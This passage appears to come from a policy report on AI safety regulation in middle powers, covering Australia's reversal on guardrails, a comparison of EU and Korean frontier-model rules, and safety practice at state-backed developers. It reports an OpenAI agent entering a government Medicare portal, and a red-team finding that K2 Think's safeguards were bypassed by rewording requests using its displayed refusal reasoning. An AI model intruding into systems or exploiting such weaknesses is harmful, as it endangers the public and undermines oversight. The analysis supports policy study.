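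The department argued that existing regulation was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and that voluntary commitments were not enough. It also expected that rules compatible with those of other countries would help attract foreign investment and prevent a regulatory "race to the bottom". It placed its proposal alongside the EU's AI Act, Canada's AIDA and the British plan.

The push to drop Australia's AI guardrails came partly from within government. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until reviews of existing law were complete. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2025) reproduces the draft recommendation, which would allow the guardrails only where neither existing law nor new technology-neutral rules could deal with the harm. The same month, Startup Daily's *The Australian government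 is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) reported that the governing party's MPs were split on the issue.

In its final report that December, the Productivity Commission (2025) warned that badly designed regulation could stifle AI investment without making people safer. It estimated that AI would probably add about A$116 billion to Australia's GDP over a decade, or about A$26 billion on a more cautious assumption. These estimates don't measure how much the guardrails would have reduced those gains. A 1 percent reduction in the larger figure would have been A$1.16 billion, but the guardrails could also have increased the gains if they had raised public trust enough to speed up adoption.

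The Australian government abandoned the guardrails on 2 December 2025. MinterEllison wrote in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that the government's light-touch approach seemed designed to speed up investment. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the government said its new plan partly reflected feedback on the guardrails. IAPP also saw Australia as the latest of several jurisdictions to respond to concerns that AI regulation would hold back investment.

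The timing suggests that governments were watching each other. Australia had compared its plan with those of Canada, Britain and the EU. Canada's died in January 2025, Britain's was delayed, and the European Commission proposed a delay to the EU's 13 days before Australia's announcement. If Australia had gone ahead, it would have been regulating while its peers held back.

Fear of losing investors to countries with looser rules could explain this pattern, as could American pressure. Trump had revoked the previous administration's main AI safety order in January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation the following month. Australia may also have seen less benefit in the guardrails once there were fewer foreign laws to align with, a reason that does not depend on competition between countries.

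Technology companies wanted Australia to adopt a broad copyright exception for AI training, like those in Japan and Singapore. The government ruled this out in October 2025, weeks before it dropped the guardrails, even though an exception would have been an obvious way to match its regional rivals. Competition with other middle powers may have contributed to the decision on guardrails, but the government wasn't loosening every rule that put investors off.

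A wish to protect national champions also doesn't explain very well why Australia didn't adopt the guardrails. Australia has no developer like Mistral, and the guardrails would have imposed costs on everyone who built or used high-risk AI, including banks, hospitals and employers. The most likely motive was to spare domestic business in general from those costs, which official economic advice supported.

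### The new rules of 2026

The Australian government was moving back towards regulation before it learned that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, but the prime minister had already announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, mainly for data centres, on 15 July. *AI in Australia's interests*, the accompanying release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, said that large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid.

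These obligations are expensive. Australia offered faster approvals and one set of national rules in return, but it was still confident enough to make data-centre investors pay for electricity infrastructure that other countries compete to provide cheaply. Electricity matters far more to these investors than the cost of testing a model, so a government desperate for their money would have imposed other obligations first.

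In *AI in Australia's interests*, the speech that announced the standards, Albanese (2026) still warned that trying to legislate for every possible risk could mean "missing out on investment altogether". He also said that getting the rules right would make Australia more appealing to investors. The government had cited investment as a reason to propose guardrails in 2024, and in 2026 it cited investment as a reason both to regulate and to limit regulation. Ministers' statements about investment are therefore weak evidence of what caused any of these decisions.

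The breach explains the later rules on model safety much better. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties sent early advice to the prime minister. The committee wanted to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to require developers training models in Australia to give security agencies early access to new models. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, which weakens the argument that any new duty would drive developers away.

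The government plans to impose six duties on frontier AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Two are the independent evaluations and rapid incident reports it announced on 10 November. Companies would also have to manage serious risks from their models, keep security controls in place during development and deployment, publish their safety and security frameworks, and comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

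Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

Governments also seem to compete for prestige as rule-makers. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, quotes him as wanting it to be a "global leader" that influences how other countries respond. "First mover" is an exaggeration, since the EU already requires evaluations and incident reports for the most capable models. Competition for prestige would raise standards, but here Australia was responding to a breach, and the ambition may be little more than a way to present that response.

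The reversal suggests that competitive pressure to keep AI rules loose can be strong but short-lived. Australia went from abandoning mandatory guardrails to announcing a regulator in just over eleven months, under the same prime minister. Nothing suggests that competition for data centres weakened in between. The same parliamentary committee's final report, described in Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, supports training frontier models in Australia, subject to conditions. The change was that voters and ministers had seen an AI agent break into a government system.

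One country's response to one breach can't show how often this will happen. The incident was unusually likely to provoke a response because a foreign company's model entered a system linked to a much-loved public service, and the company took about three months to tell anyone. A gradual harm, or one caused by a domestic firm, might not have had the same effect.

Australia may also give way to a different kind of pressure. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* reports that on 20 November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Such a tax could reduce investment in Australia however strict its safety rules are. That might persuade ministers that they have less to lose by regulating, or make them more anxious to keep existing investors.

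Australia's new duties are not law yet. The government has not set the penalties or a date for introducing the bill, and Britain still has no AI bill 29 months after promising one. The duties also cover much less than the guardrails Australia abandoned. An Australian employer that uses AI to reject job applicants, for example, would have no new obligations. The duties apply only to frontier developers, all of which are foreign, so they are politically easier to impose than rules that would also bind Australian companies.

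## The safety rules middle powers have adopted and copied

Australia wants other countries to adopt the duties it plans to impose on frontier developers. Competition between middle powers could raise standards if governments tried different rules and copied the ones that worked. The idea comes from American federalism. In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a "laboratory" and try a policy without risk to the rest of the country.

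A regulatory laboratory needs governments that adopt different rules, someone to measure the results, and other governments that learn from them. Middle powers have written many different rules, but almost nobody has measured their effects, so the governments that copied rules from each other mostly copied untested ones.

### Many provisions, few of them binding

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues gives the fullest picture of how the rules differ. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, regulations, guidelines, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU. They kept 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI and extracted 382 provisions in four areas:

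- assessing risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society
- evaluating models, or checking what companies claim about them
- prohibiting particular uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Every jurisdiction except South Africa had at least one provision. But only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 percent) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

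Even the binding provisions often don't apply to the companies that build the models. Britain has 12, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Brazil has 18, in rules on crime, courts and elections.

The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them in binding law. Ninety allow companies or public bodies to assess themselves, and 30 allow an independent third party to do it, with some offering a choice. Most provisions that call for safety testing don't specify what result would count as a failure. Only two documents, the EU's Code of Practice and the UK AI Security Institute's description of its own approach, call for "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model helps someone do a dangerous task compared with what they could do already.

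Duties to report serious incidents are rarer still, appearing in 27 provisions. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Two are EU law and the third is a Brazilian rule about generative AI in the courts. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample had a binding rule in force that required model providers to report serious incidents. The sample leaves out the United States, where California requires such reports from large frontier developers.

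The rules vary a lot, as they must if countries are to test different approaches. On the risk that people lose control of an AI system, for example, ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive humans. New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and about kill switches. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions, while the EU's Code of Practice sets out when developers should not proceed with a model. No two of these share a threshold or a trigger, so their results would be hard to compare.

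### What the mapping leaves out

A race to the bottom is a decline over time, but Schwab and colleagues measured only a single date, so their 22 percent can't show whether safety standards are rising or falling. Much of what they mapped dates from 2023 to 2026, so there must be more rules on paper than before. But ChatGPT and its rivals arrived around the same time, and they would have prompted new rules even if middle powers had not been competing.

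A count of existing rules also leaves out abandoned ones. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, so its row in the results is empty, just as it would be if it had never drafted one. Canada's failed AI bill is also missing from the totals. Anyone studying the effects of competition would want to count these cases.

The mapping covers only the texts of the rules. The researchers did not check whether companies file the reports or whether regulators read them. They counted roughly one provision per section of a document, so a country with long guidelines can outscore one with a short, strict law. They left out defence and national security, where governments have the strongest reasons to exempt themselves. They chose the twenty jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages don't describe middle powers in general.

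The EU scores high partly because Schwab and colleagues took their definitions and severity thresholds from the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima Process, a choice they say favours the EU. They also tested whether including documents about "generative AI" had tilted the results towards rules on outputs and away from rules on models. When they removed the twelve documents that qualified only because they were about generative AI, the pattern held.

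Language models did much of the extraction, and the researchers checked each record against the original. For Korean, Hebrew, Arabic and German texts, they had to rely on machine translation with extra checks. This matters because one of the paper's most important claims depends on the wording of a Korean law.

### What the EU requires of model developers

The strictest duties in the sample apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue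 delay".

The AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to fix a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other middle power in the sample combines a duty to test with a body that can act on the results.

The Act leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers risks including major accidents, loss of control and help with biological weapons. A developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following official technical standards would. No such standards exist yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that haven't signed it, so the most detailed safety rules any middle power has produced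 apply only to companies that agreed to them.

The developer, which is best placed to notice problems, also keeps a lot of discretion over testing and reporting. The Act lets it run its own tests, and under the code it reports a near miss to the AI Office only if it concludes that the near miss seriously undermines the model's safety case.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the sample that attaches duties to a property of the model itself. Its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The law is also industrial policy, supporting data centres, training data and start-ups as well as regulating them. Its purposes include protecting human rights and "strengthening national competitiveness", in the translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET, *Framework Act on the Development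 of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold the government sets by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The decree put the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The rules cover a system above the threshold only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and serious harm. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) reports that no Korean model had reached the threshold, and that only a few American models probably had.

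A rough calculation supports him. SK Telecom's consortium used up to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. If every chip had run without a break at 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, the total would have been

1,536 × 73 × 86,400 × 2.25 × 10^15 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is less than a quarter of the Korean threshold. Real training runs usually achieve less than half of a chip's peak speed, so the true figure is probably around or below the EU's lower threshold. Korea has passed a binding safety law for the largest models, but for now the law places no duties on the country's own national champions. This may simply reflect a view that smaller models are less dangerous, but a government that wanted to protect domestic companies would also have reason to set the threshold this high.

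| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | 10^25 operations, which the developer can contest | 10^26 operations, plus two further tests |
| **Risk assessment** | Required | Required, with results sent to the ministry |
| **Testing the model** | Required, including adversarial testing | No particular test named |
| **Serious incidents** | Developer must report them to the AI Office | Developer must monitor and respond, but the Act sets up no reporting channel |
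| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, or 15,000 times Korea's maximum of $20,000. The Korean ministry can also order a company to correct or stop what it is doing, but the penalty for ignoring such an order has the same $20,000 ceiling, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists refusing a government inspection among the grounds for a fine. A large American developer might still obey to stay on good terms with the government, but it wouldn't do so to avoid a fine this small.

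Fines have not started yet either. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published its draft decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least a year. During that time it will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. Ordinary enforcement will therefore start in late January 2027 at the earliest.

### Whether Korea makes developers test their models

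Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in their section on evaluation they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one.

The abstract seems to be right. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English contents list of the Act (2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the titles of Articles 31 and 32 start with "Obligation". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes the Act as promoting self-regulation and supporting organisations that verify and certify themselves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ministry's powers to investigate cover labelling, high-impact AI and the safety of large systems, but not a failure to get certified.

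Article 32 comes closer to requiring evaluation, because a company can hardly assess the risks of a large model without testing it in some way. But the article doesn't name a test, so a Korean regulator would find it harder than the AI Office to show that a developer had tested too little. Korea requires developers of the very largest models to assess risk, but only the EU explicitly requires them to evaluate the model.

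### Guidance in Japan and unfinished bills elsewhere

Japan took the opposite approach to Korea. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and relies on guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant Japanese provisions, none of them in binding law.

Some of the guidance may be stricter than it looks. A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI makes suppliers complete check sheets on testing and conformity, and officials check again after a major update to the model. The guideline applies only to companies that sell to the government, but they have to comply to get the contract. A Japanese expert told the researchers that businesses understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and gave the example of telecoms suppliers that the government effectively screened out through guidance that never named them.

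This is a useful correction to the 22 percent figure, since a country with no binding rules can still pressure companies, but it relies on one anonymous interviewee's account. Such guidance probably works best on Japanese firms that deal with the ministry every year, and less well on an American developer that could do without Japanese government contracts.

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE with support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, describes middle powers as structurally constrained because the companies with power over AI are mostly foreign. It says these governments tend to prefer soft law and international harmonisation. That fits Japan and Singapore quite well, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Korea faces the same constraint and chose to legislate.

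The most demanding drafts come from countries with smaller AI industries. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put binding duties on providers. According to Schwab and colleagues, they are the only texts outside the EU that would combine duties on evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting. Kenya and Nigeria would also let a regulator accredit AI auditors. None of the four had become law by the end of July 2026.

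Brazil's AI bill dates from 2023 and passed the Senate before stalling in the lower house. Kenya's was introduced only in February 2026, so it is too early to call it a failure. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's bill at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not pushed for it. Two Chilean experts expected the bill to go no further in its present form, and neither cited competition with Brazil or Peru as a reason.

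Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that governments go easy on AI when they have an industry to protect, though they don't claim to have shown it. The contrast between ambitious drafts in Kenya and voluntary guidance in Japan would fit that theory, but the EU and Korea both have AI industries and binding laws. Drafting a strict bill is also much easier than passing one, so the four countries may look tougher mainly because they have not yet had to decide whether to pass their drafts.

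### Can developers follow EU rules only in the EU?

One government's strict rule can help people in other countries even if no other government copies it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because this is cheaper than following different rules in each market. California's exhaust limits work the same way. Some countries seem to be counting on this effect for AI. An expert reviewer of the mapping said Switzerland has almost no rules because it relies on the reach of the EU's Act.

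Whether the effect works for AI depends on what the rule makes a company change. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI compliance is easy to split by market. The EU's data protection law forced companies to rebuild their databases and consent systems, after which they had no reason to keep a weaker version for everyone else. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere but provide full risk assessments and disclosures only in Europe, and the legal minimum elsewhere. The extra paperwork costs little because the expensive part, the model, is already finished.

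Schwab and colleagues also report Iradukunda's (2025) argument that this misses how the Code of Practice works. The code's safety measures apply to the model, not to products built on it. Customising a frontier model for each market would be costly, so companies that sign the code will follow it everywhere.

The two positions are closer than they look. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changing the models, and says the EU could affect practice with these models if it specified its requirements early enough. The remaining disagreement is about whether the code already requires such changes.

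Some safety measures are hard to apply only in Europe. A company that protects its model's parameters from thieves protects the same file for customers in Lagos and Berlin. A dangerous-capability test needs doing only once, and the developer then knows the result everywhere, even if it shares the report only with the AI Office. A company can much more easily drop a filter that blocks certain requests, or a delay before release, outside Europe. In response to other EU rules, companies have already held back products in Europe alone.

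Safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, lies in between. Suppose a developer earns €10 billion a year outside the EU, and maintaining a second, less cautious version would cost €20 million. It will sell the cautious version everywhere unless doing so loses it more than €20 million, or 0.2 percent of that revenue. Europe's safeguards would therefore spread as long as customers elsewhere hardly notice them, which is plausible for refusing to help with biological weapons but less so for anything that slows down ordinary coding.

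CCIA (2025), a lobby group for large technology companies, told the Korean government that tailoring identical transparency mechanisms to each regulatory system would add unnecessary costs and make products inconsistent for users. It asked Korea to recognise compliance with other countries' rules. CCIA has an incentive to exaggerate the costs, but its complaint is still some evidence that companies don't find it easy to keep a separate version for each country, even of paperwork.

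None of this shows that the code has changed how developers behave. Several of them published safety frameworks before the code existed, and the code drew on those frameworks. California now also requires large frontier developers to publish one. A company that tests its models for dangerous capabilities in every market could be following the code, California's law or its own earlier policy. A better test would be whether developers apply requirements unique to the EU to models they don't sell in Europe.

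### What governments copied from each other

Laws have clearly spread from one government to another, and Korea is the best-documented case. Park, a Seoul law professor who campaigned to amend Korea's Act, shows that the Act's overall design came from the EU, though its duties are milder. The term "high-impact AI" came from Canada's AIDA, and the safety duties for very large systems drew partly on California's Senate Bill 1047.

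Two of these three models never became law. California's governor vetoed the Senate bill in September 2024, three months before Korea's parliament voted, and Canada's bill died eleven days after the vote. The EU's Act was already law, but its duties on general-purpose AI models were still more than seven months from taking effect. When Korea voted, none of the three had produced results it could learn from.

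Rivalry with other middle powers does not seem to have been the main motive for copying. According to Park, the reasons were domestic: the science ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and it needed to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers who wanted strong safeguards. Park is a critic of the result, so he may be ungenerous about the ministry's reasons, but his account suggests that competition with Japan or Singapore to raise standards played little part.

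Other countries have also passed or drafted general AI laws. Vietnam adopted one in December 2025, and Peru's implementing rules took effect in January 2026, on the same day as Korea's Act. One of the Chilean experts described the Chilean government's text as closely modelled on the EU's. But a shared format is weaker evidence of copying than a shared phrase, and mostly one part of the EU's law has spread. Schwab and colleagues found that governments outside Korea took up the EU's category of high-risk uses, such as hiring, but none of them adopted its category of general-purpose models by name.

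Governments have mostly copied the parts of the AI Act that the EU has since delayed, and have left out its rules for frontier developers, which are in force. This makes some sense for a country that has many employers and banks to regulate but no frontier developer. As a result, the spread of EU-style laws has done little to increase the number of governments checking the most capable models.

Korea also shows that governments can copy each other in backing away from regulation. After Canada's bill lapsed and the Trump administration attacked European regulation in early 2025, pressure grew in Seoul to postpone the Act. A bill to suspend the Act's regulatory duties for three years failed. The ministry then narrowed those duties through its decree and guidelines, which didn't require changing the law.

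As Park explains, the Act protects "users" of high-impact AI, and the ministry decided that a business using an AI system counts as a user. If a company buys software to screen job applicants, the law's main protections now go to the company, not the applicants. The ministry also limited the high-impact category largely to systems that work without human involvement, and said that few existing uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars. An inventory of laws would not show either of these decisions.

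Competition is a more plausible cause here. The ministry was responding to fears that Korea would fall out of step with other countries and to the national goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers. Park also mentions concern about trade friction with the United States and the interests of domestic platforms such as Naver and Kakao. Outsiders can't separate these motives, but reaching third place would mean beating every other middle power, so rivalry had a larger role in loosening the Korean rules than in creating them.

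### The missing measurements

Governments could still learn from each other's mistakes if somebody recorded what happened after a rule took effect, but very few such records exist. The clearest report of changed behaviour in Schwab and colleagues comes from an expert on Chile, who said that companies at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation to be open about their use of AI, but that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. By contrast, a Canadian expert said that a voluntary code has little effect because the major frontier developers never signed it. Both reports are anecdotes, and neither concerns a dangerous capability.

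Incident counts don't help much yet in judging these rules. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. More people used AI in 2025 and more journalists wrote about it, so the number could rise even if every product became safer. To compare countries, researchers would need to know how many incidents happened under each country's rules and how much people used AI there. Half the jurisdictions in the mapping have no reporting duty of their own, so they lack the most obvious way to count incidents.

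Some rules would produce poor evidence even if governments enforced them. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that tends to oppose strict technology regulation, criticises Korean oversight as "box-ticking paperwork" and calls for tests of whether AI systems achieve the intended outcomes. The criticism is reasonable despite that leaning, because a ministry that checks only that a risk plan exists won't learn whether the plan works. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the mapping require anyone to share the findings with a named authority, so most of what companies learn stays with them.

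Comparing India and the EU could eventually show which approach to incident reporting brings in more and better reports. The EU backs its reporting duties with fines. India's guidelines deliberately separate a national incident database from penalties so that companies can report failures without fear of punishment. Aviation regulators have long used a similar approach to learn about near misses. Other governments could easily copy whichever system works better. In July 2026, the Indian database was still only a proposal.

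## Safety practice among state-backed model developers

A developer can test its models carefully even if no law requires it, and a government that funds a model can make testing a condition of the funding. Most state-backed developers have published little about how they test for severe risks, and their governments have mainly asked for capability and independence from foreign suppliers. How much this matters depends on the risk, because nearly all their models are well behind the frontier.

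### Adapted models and models built from scratch

According to CNAS, most of the national models whose origins are public are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, such as text in a national language. Three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, with Google's Gemma and France's Mistral tied for second. Chinese base models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its AlemLLM with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

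Developers are training about 40 percent of the model projects from scratch, a new high. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, at least 40 times as many.

The Indian start-up Sarvam built an earlier model on one of Mistral's, then trained its own models from scratch and launched them around the Delhi AI summit in February 2026.

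A team that fine-tunes a foreign model inherits the model's safety training and flaws, and usually can't find out what was in the original training data. Training from scratch gives a team control over both the data and the safety training, but the team then has to do all the safety work itself.

### What the developers have published and signed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that have published a framework.

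The table compares developers using the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026.

| Developer | Safety framework | Signed the EU code | Weights anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Promised, not published | Yes | Many models |
| Cohere (Canada) | Promised and published | Yes | Some models, mainly for non-commercial use |
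| LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (South Korea) | No promise, none listed | No | Yes |
| G42 (UAE) | Promised and published | No | Some models |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Promised, not published | No | Yes, the Falcon models |
| Sarvam (India) | No promise, none listed | No | Yes |
| Apertus team (Switzerland) | No promise, none listed | No | Yes, with training data and code |

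G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi and have close ties to its government, yet only G42 had published a safety framework. Competition with other countries affects both, so it can't explain the difference. The developers' own choices, or their customers' demands, probably matter more.

A missing signature on the EU code says less than a missing framework, because most of these developers make no models advanced enough for its safety chapter. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, has up to 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took

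6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Publishing a framework is also a fairly weak standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies and finds that a framework combining the best current practice in every area would get 54 percent, triple the median of about 18 percent. Many of the commitments are so vague that outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept them.

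### Mistral's poor grades

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Mistral, the only middle-power company graded, came last with 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic led with 2.66. Mistral failed five of the six areas and got a D- for sharing information. The reviewers criticised its lack of a published framework and its leaders' habit of playing down the most severe risks.

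This score partly reflects how little Mistral discloses. The company did not answer the institute's survey, and the experts graded mostly on public evidence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, a cause the institute campaigns for. But Mistral also did badly on safety benchmarks, which test the models directly.

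Mistral may have a framework that the public hasn't seen. Under the EU code, a company with a model that poses systemic risk has to give its framework to the AI Office but doesn't have to publish all of it.

Mistral offers some safety tools, including Shieldstral, an open-weight model introduced in August 2026 that checks text and images against rules the user writes in ordinary language (SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026)). Businesses can use it to filter another model's output. But Mistral also publishes the weights of models such as Medium 3.5, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. Anyone who runs those weights can leave the filter out.

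Mistral also discloses little about its training data, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives it zero for explaining how it acquires the data. Apertus's developers, by contrast, published their data and code, so outsiders can check what the model learned. Apertus is the closest real example of the cautious public entrant that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, though it is too far behind its competitors to slow them down.

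Some developers outside the middle powers also have low standards, including the American company xAI and China's DeepSeek, which both failed the index. Among the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some made their decisions depend on what competitors do. This is the index's clearest evidence that competition lowers standards, and it concerns competition among frontier developers.

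### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests of the other developers' models are scarce. One of the best known is of K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university built on Qwen and released in September 2025, after G42 had published a safety framework. The security company Adversa AI said it got past the model's safeguards within hours. K2 Think displayed its reasoning, including hints about why it had refused a request, so an attacker could reword the request until the model complied.

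South Korea's AI Safety Institute had tested 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, but none before release (Money Today, *Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). The best-known published result is for Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which scored higher than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks (MLex, *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*, 2025). Both foreign models were more than a year old by then, which made the comparison easier for Kakao.

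The institute has also run safety tests for the government's national model contest. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, described the tests in an interview with ZDNet Korea (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*) and said the institute supplies evidence but cannot block a release, so the effect of its tests depends largely on how the ministry uses them when deciding which companies to fund.

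### How much safety counts in South Korea's contest

The Korean government launched a contest in June 2025 to produce a national model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It picked five teams that August and planned to eliminate one every six months. *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* (The Asia Business Daily) reports that teams did well in the selection if they had built their own models and planned to share them.

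In the second round, in August 2026, four teams competed for 100 points:

- 25 for an international benchmark of capability
- 15 for a Korean benchmark
- 35 from ten outside experts
- 25 from users, including 185 members of the public

Safety was one of seven areas in the Korean benchmark, alongside mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean language and following instructions (Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026)). If the seven areas counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100.

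Those points could hardly have changed the result. SK Telecom scored highest on the Korean benchmark, with 13.4 out of 15, and the average was 13.05. Motif Technologies, which was eliminated, scored 12.7, according to *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026). These figures imply that all four teams were within about 0.7 points of each other across all seven areas. On the international capability benchmark, the best and worst teams were four points apart.

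Safety may have counted for a little more in the expert scores. Han and Kim report that LG's system for assuring reliability won praise, and the experts also reviewed whether teams met minimum standards, including ethical ones. But most of their criteria were about strategy, technology and benefits to the Korean AI industry.

The ministry took independence much more seriously than safety. Naver was the only one of the original five teams with a safety framework on METR's list. The ministry eliminated it in the first round, in January 2026, after deciding that its use of a component of Alibaba's Qwen made its model insufficiently independent. A weak safety score would have lowered a team's total by at most a couple of points.

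The timetable may also discourage careful testing. The Future Society's estimate for the EU assumed that internal evaluation of the largest models takes more than five months, while Korean teams had about six months per round to build a model and have it judged. Smaller models need less testing, so the two periods aren't directly comparable, but a team that spent two extra months on safety would have used a third of its round to earn very few points.

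The Korean government could easily change these incentives by giving chips only to teams that pass a safety test. Each team in the third round gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which cost around 40 billion won (about $30 million) to lease. That is more than 1,300 times the maximum fine under Korea's AI Basic Act, so the test requirement would be a far stronger incentive than the law.

In October, officials were still working out the third-round criteria with the competing companies, according to an interview with Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry expects to choose two winners in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

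### India's mission

The IndiaAI Mission selects proposals and gives the winners, including Sarvam, subsidised computing. Unlike Korea, it doesn't eliminate developers in scored rounds, so it has no safety score to compare with Korea's. Its budget gives a rough idea of its priorities. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees (more than $1 billion), of which about 20 crore, or 0.2 percent, was for "safe and trusted AI". Officials may still have considered safety when they chose developers, and other parts of the budget may fund some safety work.

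In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue that India also lacks a coordinated way to manage models after release. Repeated updates can gradually change how a model behaves, and nobody is clearly responsible for tracking those changes or correcting bias. Both authors work for Accenture, a consultancy that sells this kind of help, but the concern is reasonable because further training can undo earlier safety work.

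### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

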